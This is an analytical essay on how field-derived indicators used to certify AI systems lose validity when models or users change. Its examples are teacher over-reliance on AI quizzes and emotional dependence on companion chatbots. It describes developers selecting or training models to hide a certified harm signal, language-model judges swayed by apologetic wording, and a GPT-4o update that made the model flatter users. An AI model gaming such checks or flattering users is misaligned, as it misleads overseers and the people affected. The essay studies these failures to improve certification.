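# Keeping field-derived certification indicators valid when AI models and their users change

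## What a field-derived indicator is and how a certificate comes to depend on it

A field-derived indicator is a countable sign of harm that researchers choose because fieldwork with real users showed that it accompanies the harm. With an AI system, the harm might be that people stop thinking for themselves, and the sign might be how often they accept the system's drafts unchanged. An organisation that certifies AI systems can set a limit on the sign and grant certificates to the systems that stay under it. But the fieldwork covered one version of a model and one group of users. Developers replace models often and people change how they use them, so an auditor may keep counting the sign after it has stopped accompanying the harm.

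Fieldwork here means ethnography and closely related methods. An ethnographer spends a long time among a group of people in their own setting, often joining in what they do, and tries to understand their behaviour as they understand it themselves. Anthropologists developed the method in the early twentieth century, and the other social sciences took it up. It mostly produces descriptions, such as field notes, interviews and accounts of particular incidents. Someone has to turn these descriptions into a count before a limit can be set.

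Field-derived indicators are worth the trouble because most tests of AI happen outside the field. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), an analysis of how existing AI measures relate to harms, found a significant gap between where evaluators take measurements and where harms occur. For example, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) can show whether a chatbot writes a correct quiz for a teacher, but not whether the teacher still reads it.

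Loss of judgement is a construct, something an evaluator wants to measure but can't observe directly. An indicator is an observable stand-in for it. Indicator validity is how far the indicator still tracks the harm it was chosen for in a stated system, group and setting, so an indicator can be valid for one chatbot and the teachers who use it but invalid for another. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) is a position paper that draws on 28 deployment cases. It uses the term "proxy displacement" for treating a convenient measure as the construct without evidence that it is valid. In one case, a health-care algorithm used the insurer's costs to judge how much care patients needed, and it enrolled too few Black patients.

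The international standard ISO/IEC 17000:2020 defines certification as attestation by a third party, as reproduced in Gaia-X's *Certification*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure association. A product, process, system or person may be assessed, according to IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), an explanation from the former International Accreditation Forum. To attest is to issue a statement, after a decision, that somebody has demonstrated the fulfilment of specified requirements. Gaia-X's *Attestation* includes the standard's caution that such a statement gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself. If the specified requirement is a limit on an indicator, then the certifier attests that the system stays under the limit. The definition does not address whether staying under the limit still means little harm.

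### From a teacher's worry to a count

*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) describes most of the path from observation to indicator. It presents a six-stage framework for evaluating AI in the settings where people use it, and applies all six stages to an illustrative case of a school that wants to know whether teachers and students rely too heavily on a chatbot. Nobody collected classroom data for the case, so it shows how the stages connect but not how well they work.

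In Stage 1, evaluators use workshops, interviews or a joint mapping of how work gets done to find out what school leaders, teachers and the community expect and fear from the chatbot. They collect written policy as well as unwritten practical knowledge. A language model can search curricula and policies for points that people overlooked. The evaluators then condense all this into a named construct, here over-reliance, the risk that teachers and students hand their own decisions over to the chatbot. The stage ends with a document that Schwartz and colleagues call a context brief. In the interview study *Relief or displacement?* (2025), many teachers feared that over-reliance would make their teaching generic or detached from students' needs, and several considered it unacceptable to use generative AI without critical review.

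"Over-reliance" is still too vague to observe, so Stage 2 narrows it to changes in how teachers review content and how far they defer decisions. Evaluators also choose their methods at this stage, ranging from scripted computer tests, through usability studies and field tests, to studies that follow people for months. Only methods towards the long-term end of this range can detect effects that build over time. An evaluation design plan records the scenarios, sampling and metrics.

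In Stage 3, people use the system in trials. For the school, the participants might be teachers from different schools, with varying seniority and experience of AI. Schwartz and colleagues also recommend recruiting people who don't use AI and giving their responses extra weight, since a sample of enthusiasts would skew the results. Automated runs can accompany the human trials. The evaluators record every departure from the plan, because recruitment falls short and people use the tool in unexpected ways.

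The count appears in Stage 4. The example in *CIRCLE* is how often a teacher reviews AI-generated quizzes for the required learning outcomes. Evaluators can follow this through chatbot transcripts, students' quiz results and records of what the teacher did next, and a scoring rubric maps those raw observations onto a metric. The findings report gives estimates with intervals and a breakdown across groups. In Stage 5 the evaluators take the results back to the participants and other stakeholders, discuss what they mean locally, and write a plain-language insights brief. (Stage 6 is monitoring after deployment.)

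Schwartz and colleagues do not say at what level a school should act or a system should fail. A certification scheme would have to decide how many unreviewed quizzes in a single classroom count as a sign of over-reliance, and how many such classrooms are too many for the system to be certified.

A more serious gap lies between Stage 1 and Stage 4. Schwartz and colleagues argue that working from stakeholders' own concerns strengthens construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is intended to capture. That seems right, but stakeholders' agreement only makes an indicator plausible. It doesn't show that the classrooms with many unreviewed quizzes are the ones where teachers have stopped judging. To show that, somebody has to measure both in the same classrooms.

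Accepting AI-drafted quizzes may be a poor sign that a teacher over-relies on AI. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) reports that nine of 13 teachers accepted AI drafts or substantial help with quizzes and tests. None accepted an AI draft of learning objectives, and ten used AI on objectives only for formatting, suggesting ideas or checking the wording. The sample is small, and the interview question was about using AI to format objectives, which may have steered the answers. Still, a teacher in this group might decide what pupils should learn and then accept an AI-drafted quiz unchanged, and an indicator based on quizzes would count that teacher as over-reliant.

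### The indicator in numbers

We can calculate how often an indicator makes such mistakes. Suppose 200 classrooms use the same chatbot (all numbers in this example are invented). The indicator flags a classroom if its teacher uses most AI-drafted quizzes unedited. Fieldworkers visit all 200 and separately assess whether the teacher has stopped exercising judgement. They conclude that the teacher has done so in 40 classrooms, which count as harmed.

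| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Unharmed | 16 | 144 | 160 |
| Total | 48 | 152 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of harmed cases that the indicator flags, 32 of 40, or 80%. Specificity is the share of unharmed cases that it leaves unflagged, 144 of 160, or 90%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are harmed, 32 of 48, or about 67%. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged cases that are unharmed, 144 of 152, or about 95%. So a third of the flagged teachers are exercising their judgement well, and the indicator misses eight harmed classrooms.

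Low sensitivity is easy to overlook because the flags don't show which cases were missed. Mondal and Bhardwaj cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely deployed hospital warning system for sepsis, which missed 67% of cases (a sensitivity of 33%) despite strong results in internal validation.

Unlike sensitivity and specificity, predictive value also depends on how common the harm is. If only 10 of the 200 classrooms were harmed, the same indicator would flag 8 of them along with 19 unharmed ones, and its positive predictive value would drop to about 30%.

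### A real attempt, with companion chatbots

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, come closer to a table of this kind with real data. They study companion chatbots, which people use as friends, partners or confidants. They drew on 44 published papers to list 14 behaviours that may point to emotional over-reliance. For example, users may give the chatbot authority over how to interpret their own feelings, or say that it understands them in a way other people don't. A separate search yielded 35 kinds of relational harm, which are bad outcomes, such as distress or lost autonomy, that the relationship with the chatbot causes or worsens. After compiling both lists, the researchers turned to 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika.

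The behaviours were drawn from the literature and only then looked for in real users' conversations, so they are candidate field-derived indicators until evidence from the field ties them to harm. Nguyen and colleagues made that test possible by coding behaviour and harm separately. Three to five annotators read each conversation, and a label needed majority support. Their agreement before discussion was fairly good (a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

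Nguyen and colleagues found at least one of the 14 behaviours in 72 of the 114 conversations (63.2%) and observable harm in 12 (10.5%). If a certifier flagged every conversation with any of these behaviours, at most 12 of the 72 flagged conversations would involve observable harm, so the positive predictive value could not exceed about 17%. The most common behaviour, treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, appeared in 58 of the 72 and looks nearly useless as a warning on its own. Nguyen and colleagues similarly recommend acting on recurring combinations of behaviours, and they say their data can't establish whether any behaviour predicts later harm.

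A cautious certifier should place only limited trust in even the 12, for two reasons. Annotators could see harm only if it surfaced in the chat, so a user who quietly stopped meeting friends would count as unharmed. The same annotators also coded both behaviours and harms from the same text, using categories that overlap. "Emotional dependence" is listed as a behaviour and "dependency" as a harm, and the two often occurred together. Some of that association may come from how they are defined. The invented fieldworkers above avoid this problem by judging the teacher separately from the quiz count.

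Counting behaviours by hand is slow, so Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether language models could do it. They tried three open models with various prompts and called a behaviour satisfactorily detectable if at least one configuration passed a threshold they had set themselves for F1, a score that combines sensitivity with positive predictive value (which computer scientists call precision). Twelve of the 14 behaviours passed, but picking the best of many configurations on the same annotated data tends to make results look better than they are. No configuration found a single instance of the other two behaviours, which were saying that the chatbot reduces one's need for other people and returning compulsively after trying to stop. Both are close to what most people would mean by over-reliance, but the models had little to detect because the behaviours occurred only five times and once,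 respectively.

The researchers also built the test sets with one positive example for every four negatives, so that they could compare rare behaviours with common ones. Positives can be much rarer in real conversations. Claims that the chatbot is uniquely understanding, for example, occurred 16 times in 12,726 user turns. At the test sets' ratio, a detector with an illustrative sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 98% would be right in about 92% of its flags. At 16 in 12,726, the same detector would find about 14 true cases and raise about 254 false alarms, so only about 5% of its flags would be right. Nguyen and colleagues warn that precision in real deployment still needs to be validated.

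A certificate built on such a detector would depend both on the link between the behaviour and the harm and on how well the detector's output matches the behaviour. Good F1 scores are evidence only of the match between output and behaviour.

### Making the count comparable between sites

Certification usually covers a product in many places, and one school's count is of little use to another if the two counted different things. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) describe the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), an attempt to fix this that is based at Virginia State University. The work on CIRCLE took place within FRAME, which is building a "testing sandbox" where large remote panels carry out realistic tasks with commercial AI systems. Software logs whether participants used or ignored the AI, how many steps they took, whether they overrode its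 recommendations and whether they went back to their old way of working. Scripted sessions run through the same scenarios without people. Evaluators label both kinds of session with the same rubrics, once through human-grounded scoring and once with a language model, and learn what automated scoring misses from where the labels differ.

A "metrics hub" then sorts the results into six families of indicators: usage and reach, patterns of task and interaction, access and performance across contexts, signals of risk and harm, organisational value, and longer-term cultural effects. Over-reliance falls under patterns of task and interaction, along with rework and workarounds. For the quiz indicator, shared scenarios and rubrics would ensure that "unedited" means the same thing at every site and that teachers have comparable drafts to edit. Without them, a ten-point gap between two schools might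 reflect only how much editing the drafts needed.

FRAME's infrastructure is still in development, and Schwartz and Waters keep the formulas at a high level and report no results. To keep results comparable, the panels work in recreated settings, which lack some features of real ones. A recreated classroom, for example, has no pupils whom the teacher will have to face again. Schwartz and Waters accept that they are using proxies and warn that a proxy can mislead if nobody has validated it against its construct, as when "passing a safety filter" is taken for safe behaviour in the world. To address this problem, Mondal and Bhardwaj propose that evaluators list each construct beside its indicators and the reasons for trusting them, and check easily collected metrics against outcomes from real deployments, much as clinical researchers check a biomarker against patient outcomes. This is also a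 proposal, and the software company in their worked example is hypothetical.

### Does the system still pass, and does the indicator still track harm?

To turn the quiz indicator into a certificate, suppose the certifier requires that the indicator flag no more than 25% of classrooms (another invented figure). It flags 48 of 200, or 24%, and the chatbot passes. The 24% is not the rate of harm. It mixes correct flags with false ones:

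share flagged = sensitivity × share harmed + (1 − specificity) × share unharmed = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.24

Anyone who knows the sensitivity and specificity can run the calculation backwards and recover the share harmed:

share harmed = (share flagged − (1 − specificity)) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.24 − 0.10) ÷ 0.70 = 0.20

A certifier can use the second formula to draw conclusions about teachers from a count of quizzes, but only while the 80% and 90% figures hold.

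A year later the indicator flags 30 classrooms, or 15%. Recertification means deciding again whether the system meets the certificate's requirements, and on this result the system passes by a wider margin than before. With the old sensitivity and specificity, the formula estimates that about 14 classrooms are harmed. Revalidation means testing whether the indicator still tracks harm, so the fieldworkers go back. Suppose they find that 40 classrooms are harmed, as before, but that the indicator flags only 14 of them, along with the usual 16 unharmed ones. Sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 35%. A new version of the model or a change in teachers' habits could cause this.

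The error can also disadvantage the developer. If the indicator still flags 32 of the 40 harmed classrooms but its specificity drops to 70%, it now flags 48 unharmed ones too. That makes 80 flagged classrooms, or 40%, and the chatbot loses its certificate although no more teachers have been harmed.

In both cases the flags alone would have misled the certifier, and only the classroom visits exposed the error. Counting unedited quizzes takes little more than the chatbot's logs and the quizzes teachers hand out. Revalidation requires people who can assess a teacher's judgement, in enough classrooms to fill all four cells of the table, so it is more expensive and easier to put off.

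## How a model update can break an indicator

When a developer updates a chatbot, teachers stop using the version that fieldworkers observed, and the indicator based on that version can fail in three ways. The new version may remove the sign that the indicator tracks while the harm continues. It may cause a harm that nobody considered when choosing the indicator. Or the developer may have trained or designed it to do well on the certified measure. New users and new habits can also make an indicator fail without any update, but this section covers only changes to the model, with the same classrooms and teachers.

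### Fewer flags, same harm

In the hypothetical example of 200 classrooms, the indicator flags 32 of the 40 harmed classrooms and 16 of the 160 unharmed ones. Suppose the developer now releases a version that answers any short request with two draft quizzes and asks the teacher to pick one. The chatbot's log records the pick as a change to the draft, so every quiz made this way counts as edited. A long, detailed request still produces a single draft.

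In 16 of the harmed classrooms that used to be flagged, the teacher types "quiz on photosynthesis", clicks on one of the drafts and hands it out. These teachers exercise no more judgement than before, but the indicator no longer flags them. It still flags the other 16 because their teachers paste in a long request that a colleague wrote. It also still flags the 16 teachers it had flagged by mistake, since they put their thinking into the request and then use the single draft unchanged.

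| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Unharmed | 16 | 144 | 160 |
| Total | 32 | 168 | 200 |

Sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 40%, while specificity is still 90%. The share of classrooms flagged has dropped from 24% to 16%, so a chatbot that only just met the 25% limit now meets it comfortably. If the certifier puts the 16% into the formula with the old sensitivity and specificity, it estimates that about 17 classrooms are harmed, when the true number is still 40.

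A real improvement could produce the same count. If the update had cut the number of harmed classrooms to 17, the indicator at its old accuracy would flag about 14 of them and 18 of the others, again 32 in total. Without visiting classrooms, the certifier can't tell from the 32 flags whether the chatbot has helped 23 teachers recover their judgement or has helped none. The formula gives an obviously wrong result only in extreme cases. If every request produced two drafts, for example, the indicator would flag nobody, and the formula would put the share of harmed classrooms at minus 14%.

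Better drafts can also cause false positives. If a new version writes quizzes that need no corrections, careful teachers have nothing to edit, and the indicator starts to flag them. This lowers the indicator's specificity, and the developer may lose the certificate because the product improved.

### What changed between GPT-4o and its successors

Researchers have collected evidence on a real update, the replacement of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days, according to Wu (2026) in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. OpenAI removed it in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5, restored it after users objected, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and many said the newer models had lost their empathy. OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels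 of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, and someone certifying chatbots for emotional safety would want to see that reduction.

In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the complaint about empathy. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scenarios, eight about mental health and six about companionship, with ten scripted user messages in each. The messages moved from a first disclosure, through requests for advice and signs of attachment, to a resolution. Keeman and Keeman ran every scenario five times each on GPT-4o, o4-mini (a reasoning model from the intermediate generation) and GPT-5-mini (a smaller model of the GPT-5 generation). All three models got the same short instruction, which told them to be supportive and said they were not therapists. This produced 210 conversations and 2,100 replies.

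A language model then scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six dimensions, taking the preceding conversation into account. These included crisis detection, which meant recognising signs of danger and responding suitably, and advice safety, which meant avoiding harmful advice and leaving professional matters to professionals. Crisis detection has the largest weight in the composite score, at 30%.

| Mean score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | Difference between models |
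|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | not significant |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | p = 0.001 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | p < 0.001 |
| Reliability | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 | p = 0.016 |
| Consistency | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 | not significant |
| Boundary safety | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | not significant |
| Composite | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 | not significant |

Empathy hardly changed. Crisis detection improved with each successive model while advice safety declined, and the two changes largely cancelled out in the composite score. A certificate that set a limit on the composite would have shown no real change, even though the chatbot had become less likely to miss a crisis and more likely to give bad advice to a user in distress.

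Averaging over a conversation hid even more. In one scenario, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm is in acute distress. GPT-4o's crisis detection score fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, well below Keeman and Keeman's 5.0 threshold for clinical concern, but its average over the whole conversation was 6.76. GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. In the panic attack scenario, GPT-5-mini did worse than GPT-4o on advice safety, scoring 7.64 against 9.68. Each figure comes from only five runs per model.

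If these scores are roughly right, fieldworkers watching distressed people use GPT-4o would have seen it miss crises but seldom give dangerous advice. They would have looked for a sign of missed crises, such as a reply to a disclosure of self-harm that mentions no source of help, and would have had little reason to build an indicator for dangerous advice. A successor like GPT-5-mini would do better on their indicator, which would not show that it did worse on dangerous advice. Any indicator drawn from fieldwork has this bias, because fieldworkers can only observe harms that the current version causes often enough to notice.

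The scores don't show that users were wrong about empathy. Keeman and Keeman suggest that people remembered GPT-4o's occasional outstanding replies, since its scores varied more than GPT-5-mini's, and that they saw its steady refusal to give medical advice as a sign of care. This is a guess, because no users rated the replies. It also doesn't easily explain why nobody campaigned to keep o4-mini, whose empathy scores varied more than GPT-4o's. Keeman and Keeman answer that few people used o4-mini for conversation.

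It is at least as likely that the "empathy" scores measured something other than what users meant by the word. Nobody has yet checked the scores against the ratings of human experts, and the first author founded the company that owns the scoring tool. All three models had a median empathy score of 9.0, which leaves little room at the top of the scale for one to stand out. The study also tested GPT-5-mini, but it was GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. The scripted users had no history with the models and never reacted to the models' replies, whereas many of the people who protested had talked to GPT-4o for months.

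### Distress that the indicators would have missed

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language #keep4o posts from the nine days around the first removal of GPT-4o in August 2025. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, about 13% expressed dependence on it for work or other tasks, and some expressed both. Some users wrote that they were grieving and had had no chance to say goodbye to a friend. Others said that a business built around the model had suffered.

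Many also objected to the way OpenAI had made the change. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as the rest to protest in terms of users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not clearly more likely to speak of grief or betrayal. Lai makes no causal claim, but the association suggests that some of the anger came from having no say in the change. Even good scoring of the new model's replies can't measure that.

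In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) studied a Reddit community for people with AI companions, most of whom seem to have used ChatGPT rather than a dedicated companion app. They collected the 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025 and sorted them by theme with help from language models. Coping with model updates and loss accounted for 16.73% of the discussion. Some members compared the change to bereavement. Others saved old conversations or described their companion's style in writing so they could rebuild it on the next model.

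Pataranutaporn and colleagues name grief from updates as one of the community's main concerns, but the harms their overview gives rates for are emotional dependency (9.5% of posts), dissociation from reality (4.6%), avoidance of real relationships (4.3%) and suicidal thoughts (1.7%). These may all occur while someone is still using a companion. Someone who chose a countable indicator for each of these harms would have none for the distress of losing the companion.

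Several plausible indicators would have failed in the same way:

- **Signs of attachment in the chat.** The behaviours that Nguyen and colleagues listed for companion chatbots, such as treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, can appear only while people keep talking to it. If users left, or found the new model too cold to confide in, the count would fall just when they were most upset.
- **Time spent with the chatbot.** A limit on hours of use would treat a grieving user who has logged off as a success.
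- **Quality of the replies.** The new model can score well on every reply to a user who is miserable because the old one has gone.

An indicator of dependency would still have been useful if someone had read it before the update. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions and distinguished the risk of harm from harm that has already happened. They class emotional dependency as a risk and the sudden loss of a familiar model as realised harm. One participant said she could see how emotionally dependent she was on ChatGPT, and described the shock when GPT-4o disappeared in August. On this view, a high count of dependent users before an update means the update may hurt many people, but a low count afterwards doesn't show whether it did.

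Fieldworkers who studied only GPT-4o before August 2025 could hardly have observed this distress, because OpenAI had not yet withdrawn the model. Those who knew the history of companion apps might have expected it. When the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, users took the change as the death of their companion, according to a study Lai cites.

Changes meant to make a system safer can also create harms that its indicators don't cover. Several of Eom and colleagues' interviewees felt stigmatised by safety features. One said that after she expressed a feeling, ChatGPT moved her into a safety system with a noticeably different tone, which felt like a punishment. An evaluator who scores only crisis detection might well count ChatGPT's response as a success.

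*Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports an interview and diary study with 18 people who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. One man, who had built a romantic companion on GPT-4o, said that OpenAI had "lobotomized" her. He tried to recreate her on another service and got only a poor copy. Vecchione and colleagues argue that safety checks that judge a chatbot one reply at a time miss the disruption that follows an update. They also point to an April 2025 update that OpenAI rolled back because it made GPT-4o flatter users and agree too readily. OpenAI acknowledged in its own review that it had not treated this as a safety problem serious enough to stop the launch.

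It is debatable whether a certificate should count distress over a lost model as harm. Ending an unhealthy attachment might hurt for a few weeks but help for years, and OpenAI did present reduced reliance as progress. These studies cannot settle the question because none measured the same people's wellbeing before the change and again long afterwards. It seems safer to record reliance and distress from withdrawal as separate harms. If a certifier lets a fall in one offset a rise in the other, the certificate will hide the trade-off from the people harmed by the change.

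The posts and interviews are good evidence that the harm exists, but they can't show what share of GPT-4o's users suffered it. People who preferred GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag. Lai's 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, and users may dramatise their feelings for a public audience. Top-ranked Reddit posts are the ones that a sympathetic community liked most, and Eom and colleagues also recruited through Reddit. The simulated conversations allow a fair comparison of the models, but they involve no real users who could be harmed. Neither kind of study can therefore measure an indicator's sensitivity before and after the update.

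### When the developer aims at the count

So far the indicator has failed without anyone wanting it to. Once a certificate depends on a count, though, the developer has a reason to lower that count. According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart (2006) applies the law to European monetary policy. By his own account, reposted on a blog as *goodharts law* (2018), he first offered it as a humorous aside at a conference in Sydney in 1975. He recommends *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) as the best source for the original wording.

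The oil shock and high inflation of 1973–74 could have explained some weakening in the statistical relationships that central banks relied on. But Goodhart noticed that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. An auditor could make the same comparison by tracking a few signs from the original fieldwork that aren't used for certification. If those signs still accompany the harm but the one used for certification no longer does, pressure to earn the certificate is a likely cause.

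The psychologist Donald Campbell had come to a similar view of public programmes in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), which states two "pessimistic laws": the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. In a Texarkana experiment, schools hired contractors to teach children who had fallen behind and paid them based on the children's test score gains. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test.

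Campbell thought such tests could be good indicators of achievement when teachers aimed at general competence, but lost this value once the scores became the goal. The same problem affects the quiz indicator. The fieldworkers measured its sensitivity and specificity before any developer could gain from a low count. The certifier changes those conditions by rewarding a low count, so the figures may no longer hold.

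Campbell's second law concerns damage to the process being measured. He describes police departments judged by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. These confessions improved the police statistics but made the courts less just. A chatbot developer could similarly leave a small mistake in every draft quiz so that teachers have to correct it. More quizzes would count as edited, but teachers would waste time on corrections and some mistakes would reach pupils.

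The certified count can go wrong even when nobody cheats. Suppose the developer has two candidate versions and releases the one with fewer flags. Version A reduces the number of harmed classrooms from 40 to 30. With sensitivity and specificity unchanged, the indicator flags 24 of those 30 and 17 of the other 170, or 41 in all. Version B, the one with the two-draft screen, leaves 40 classrooms harmed but gets only 32 flags, so the developer releases it. Over many updates, choosing by the count will favour versions that hide the sign of harm, because hiding it is often easier than reducing the harm.

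Training can have the same effect if the indicator depends on a language model's judgement. Keeman and Keeman cite an experiment in which superficial features of a reply, especially apologetic wording, flipped language-model judges' preferences about safety by up to 98%. A developer who trains a chatbot to please a judge with this weakness may get one that apologises more without being safer.

Goodhart was writing about central banks and Campbell about government programmes, so applying their laws to certified chatbots is an extrapolation. But the incentive is much the same, and a developer controls the product and often the logs from which the count is made. An accidental break can raise or lower the count, whereas a developer who trains the model to improve the count, or selects versions by it, pushes it only towards a pass. A low count therefore becomes weaker evidence of little harm the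 longer certification has depended on it.

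## How new users and changing habits can break an indicator

Even if the developer does not change the model, people the fieldworkers never observed may start using the chatbot, or it may be used in a setting where the same behaviour has a different meaning. The original users may also change how they work with the chatbot.

### When harm is rarer or more common

Predictive value can change in a new group even if the quiz indicator keeps its sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90%. Suppose a school district with very experienced teachers adopts the same chatbot, and only 5% of its classrooms are harmed, rather than 20%. That is the same rate as 10 harmed classrooms in 200, and the general formula gives the same result as the count did:

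positive predictive value = (sensitivity × share harmed) ÷ (sensitivity × share harmed + (1 − specificity) × share unharmed) = (0.8 × 0.05) ÷ (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.30

At certification, 67% of the flags were right. The indicator wrongly flags no larger a share of unharmed classrooms than before, but there are now more unharmed classrooms and fewer harmed ones, so a smaller share of its flags is right.

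In a district of newly qualified teachers, 40% of classrooms might be harmed. Flags are then more trustworthy than at certification, but a missing flag is less reassuring:

share of unflagged classrooms that are harmed = ((1 − sensitivity) × share harmed) ÷ ((1 − sensitivity) × share harmed + specificity × share unharmed) = (0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.13

| | Experienced teachers | At certification | New teachers |
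|---|---|---|---|
| Classrooms harmed | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Classrooms flagged | 13.5% | 24% | 38% |
| Flagged classrooms that are harmed | 30% | 67% | 84% |
| Unflagged classrooms that are harmed | 1% | 5% | 13% |

How much this matters depends on what people do with the flags. If the experienced district sends a mentor to every flagged teacher, seven in ten visits go to teachers who don't need one. If the other district treats unflagged classrooms as safe, it is wrong about one in every eight of them. The certifier's estimate of the overall harm rate is still correct, because the formula that converts flag rates to harm rates uses only sensitivity and specificity. It converts a 13.5% flag rate to a 5% harm rate, and a 38% flag rate to a 40% harm rate.

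When harm is rare, though, a small error in specificity can substantially distort that estimate. If specificity among the experienced teachers is 88%, the indicator flags 15.4% of their classrooms and the formula gives a share harmed of 7.7%, which is more than 50% above the true share. The same two-point error in the original classrooms would have turned 20% into about 22%. Small differences between groups in the indicator's accuracy can therefore matter, and there are good reasons to expect differences larger than two points.

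### When the same behaviour means something else to another group

The best evidence on this comes from companion chatbots, because researchers have studied both teenagers and adults who rely on them. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as likely to come from someone aged 13 to 17. The researchers used software to group the quotations into topics, then read the original posts to interpret those topics.

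Many of these users did their most serious talking through roleplay. One found it easier to describe panic in a scene than to explain it to anyone. Others approached painful experiences through fictional scenarios or felt cared for by maternal characters they had created. Some noticed their personalities becoming more like those of the characters they played, and one was uncomfortable with how far this had gone.

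The closest adult comparison is Nguyen and colleagues' study of conversations donated by participants aged 18 to 76. They removed 41 of their 155 transcripts because these consisted only of roleplayed stories, in which a user's words may not reflect the user's own feelings. That was reasonable, but a certifier who applied the same rule to teenagers would discard conversations in which some of them disclose distress, which would lower the indicator's sensitivity. Keeping the roleplay would lower its specificity, because the indicator would also flag teenagers who write tragic characters for fun.

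An earlier study of teenagers shows how hard it is to compare them directly with adults. Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, read 318 posts about Character.AI by users who said they were 13 to 17. The most common signs of over-reliance were frustration with their own use (18.9% of posts), attachment to the bots (13.5%) and putting Character.AI before everything else (12.6%). Fifteen posts (4.7%) described quitting and then going back. Among the adults, Nguyen and colleagues found compulsive return only once in 12,726 user turns.

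The posts are not evidence that teenagers relapse far more often, because the researchers found them by searching for words such as "addict" and "quit", and so were bound to find many people struggling to stop. Someone who deletes an app and reinstalls it is also more likely to mention this on Reddit than to the chatbot. A sign that is common in posts may therefore hardly ever appear in the logs an auditor counts.

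Signs outside the chat, such as school grades, can fail too. Some teenagers reported worse grades, but grades would not have identified every affected user. One user in the 2026 study had done well in several hard classes but felt no happiness about it, and was still preoccupied with the chatbot while the teacher spoke.

None of these studies applied one instrument to both age groups, and the 2026 study had to infer age from the text. When the researchers checked their classifier on 1,000 posts, it had a positive predictive value of 95% and a sensitivity of 74%, which means it missed about a quarter of the relevant posts. The evidence shows how an indicator could work for adults and fail for teenagers, but a certifier can't use it to estimate how many points of sensitivity would be lost.

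Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 people in the United States, aged 18 to 25, who used general-purpose chatbots at least once a week. Seventy-four agreed that they felt dependent on chatbots, but even they scored on the "disagree" side overall on existing scales of AI dependence. Their median answer to "I rely too much on AI chatbots" was 2 on a four-point scale, compared with 1 for the other respondents. A certifier who counted only people who agreed with that statement would miss at least half of those who said they felt dependent.

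The scales had some value, since the dependent group scored higher on several items, and a lower cut-off might recover many of the missed cases. But part of the problem seems to be that several items concern emotional need, such as being unable to bear losing access, while only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship. When participants explained dependence in their own words, they talked about constant use, saving effort, and handing over learning and decisions.

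The dependent group typically used chatbots several times a day and the others several times a week, but session length did not clearly separate them. Milton and colleagues point out that current legislation on companion chatbots treats long sessions as the warning sign. A limit on session length might work for someone who talks to a companion all night, but it would probably miss a student who asks for help forty times a day for two minutes each time.

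The survey shows that a published scale can't simply be applied to a new group with the same cut-off. It had no older participants, so it doesn't show that the scales work better for other ages, and calling oneself dependent isn't proof of harm. Statisticians have formal tests for whether an instrument measures the same thing in the same way across groups, a property called measurement invariance.

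### When the setting changes what a behaviour means

How much people edit a draft can mean different things in different settings. For *How AI evaluation works in practice*, Fuletra and You (2026) interviewed organisations that use AI in public services. One of them, the telemedicine non-profit Intelehealth, uses how much doctors edit or override its AI's suggestions as a practical signal of the model's quality and safety. Few edits are a good sign about the model there, whereas under the quiz indicator they are a bad sign about the user.

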